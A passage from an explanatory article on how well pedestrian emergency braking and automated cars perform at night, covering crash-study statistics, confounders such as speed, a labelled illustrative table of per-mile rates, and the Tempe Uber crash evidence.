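| Daylight | 32% lower |
| Artificial light at dawn, at dusk or at night | 33% lower |
| Night, no street lighting | no difference |
| Speed limit of 25 mph or less | 32% lower |
| Speed limit of 30 to 35 mph | 34% lower |
| Speed limit of 50 mph or more | no reduction |
| Car turning | no reduction |

Pedestrian automatic emergency braking appeared to work as well under street lamps as in daylight. A study that compared only day with night would have combined results from lit and unlit roads. It might have reported a modest benefit after dark, which would have understated the benefit on lit roads and overstated it on unlit ones.

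The result for unlit roads is less certain than it appears in the table. If PAEB cut crashes by about a third elsewhere and not at all on unlit roads, an overall cut of 27% implies that about one crash in six happened on an unlit road, or roughly 100 of the 650. With 50 of those in each group, the 95% interval around "no difference" would run from 32% lower odds to 48% higher, so the data could barely rule out the benefit seen in daylight. The study's abstract reports no evidence that PAEB was effective on unlit roads, which is a weaker claim than that it was ineffective. Poor results in night-time track tests still make a real weakness likely.

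Speed makes the lighting result harder to interpret. Many unlit roads are fast rural ones, and the study found no benefit from PAEB at speed limits of 50 mph or more. A car needs about 47 m to stop from 50 mph, compared with 14 m from 25 mph. Some systems, including Volvo's on the Tempe car, also don't work for pedestrians at such speeds. So PAEB might have failed on some unlit roads in daylight too. Separating the effects of speed and darkness would take many crashes on slow unlit roads and fast lit ones, and 650 crashes are too few for that.

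Drivers who choose PAEB may also be more careful around pedestrians, which would make it look more effective than it is, or they may come to rely on it and pay less attention. Neither method fully removes these effects.

The study also covers cars that are now six to nine years old. IIHS noted at the time that the systems that did best in its own night tests were too new to be included. AAA's track results improved greatly between 2019 and 2025, so the same study of 2025 models might find some benefit on unlit roads.

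### Comparing automated cars with human drivers

Many crashes that involve automated cars provide little evidence about what those cars can see, so the same comparison between automated cars and human drivers may not show which do worse at night. Between September 2016 and March 2018, Uber's test cars had 37 crashes and other incidents while driving themselves, not counting the Tempe crash. In 33 of these another vehicle hit the test car, usually from behind, and in two a passer-by vandalised it.

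In the remaining two crashes, the test car hit something. In one it hit a bent bollard, and in the other it hit a parked car after its operator swerved to avoid oncoming traffic. Sorting all 37 crashes by lighting would mainly show when other drivers run into test cars.

A bigger fleet would supply more crashes, but researchers would also need to know how far it drives in each kind of light. Here is an example with invented numbers:

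| | Crashes by day | Crashes at night | Share at night | Crashes per million miles by day | Crashes per million miles at night |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automated cars | 60 | 40 | 40% | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Human drivers | 750 | 250 | 25% | 2.5 | 4.2 |

The automated cars crash no more often per mile at night than by day, and less than half as often as human drivers do at night. A larger share of their crashes happens at night because they do 40% of their driving then, compared with 17% for human drivers, so that share alone can wrongly suggest a problem with darkness.

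Researchers who lack mileage figures can match each automated car's crash with human-driven crashes on similar roads in similar weather. This removes some differences, but it still only compares crashes with other crashes. If a robotaxi fleet is busiest at dusk, more of its crashes will happen at dusk even if it drives well then.

Small crash counts are a further problem, especially for twilight, which is short. If a fleet has five crashes at dawn and dusk, its long-run average could plausibly be from about 2 to 12. One more crash would raise the apparent rate by a fifth. Even a reliable night-time rate from well-lit city streets would be a poor guide to the rate on unlit country roads.

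### What an investigator would need

Several different failures can lead to the same entry in a police report. Telling them apart takes evidence that few crashes leave behind:

| Possible cause | Evidence that would show it | What investigators had for Tempe |
|---|---|---|
| The camera recorded too little | raw images and light measurements | video and a later visibility check |
| The detector missed or mislabelled the person | boxes, labels and confidence over time | labels over time |
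| The software predicted or braked badly | predicted paths and braking commands | both |
| The driver was inattentive | video of the driver | video and phone records |
| The cars simply drive more at night | miles driven in each kind of light | number of trips on the route |

The Tempe crash was unusually well documented. In Cicchino's study, fewer than half of the crashes had details of lighting, speed limit and the car's movement, and none of those details shows what a sensor recorded. In the Tesla inquiry, NHTSA has asked for video, data logs, software versions and the timing of warnings for each crash. That evidence could distinguish between several of these causes.

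Crash records also leave out pedestrians whom the software missed but a driver avoided. If the operator in Tempe had been watching the road, she would probably have braked in time. Investigators would have had no crash to examine, and Uber might have kept testing software that did not account for people crossing there.
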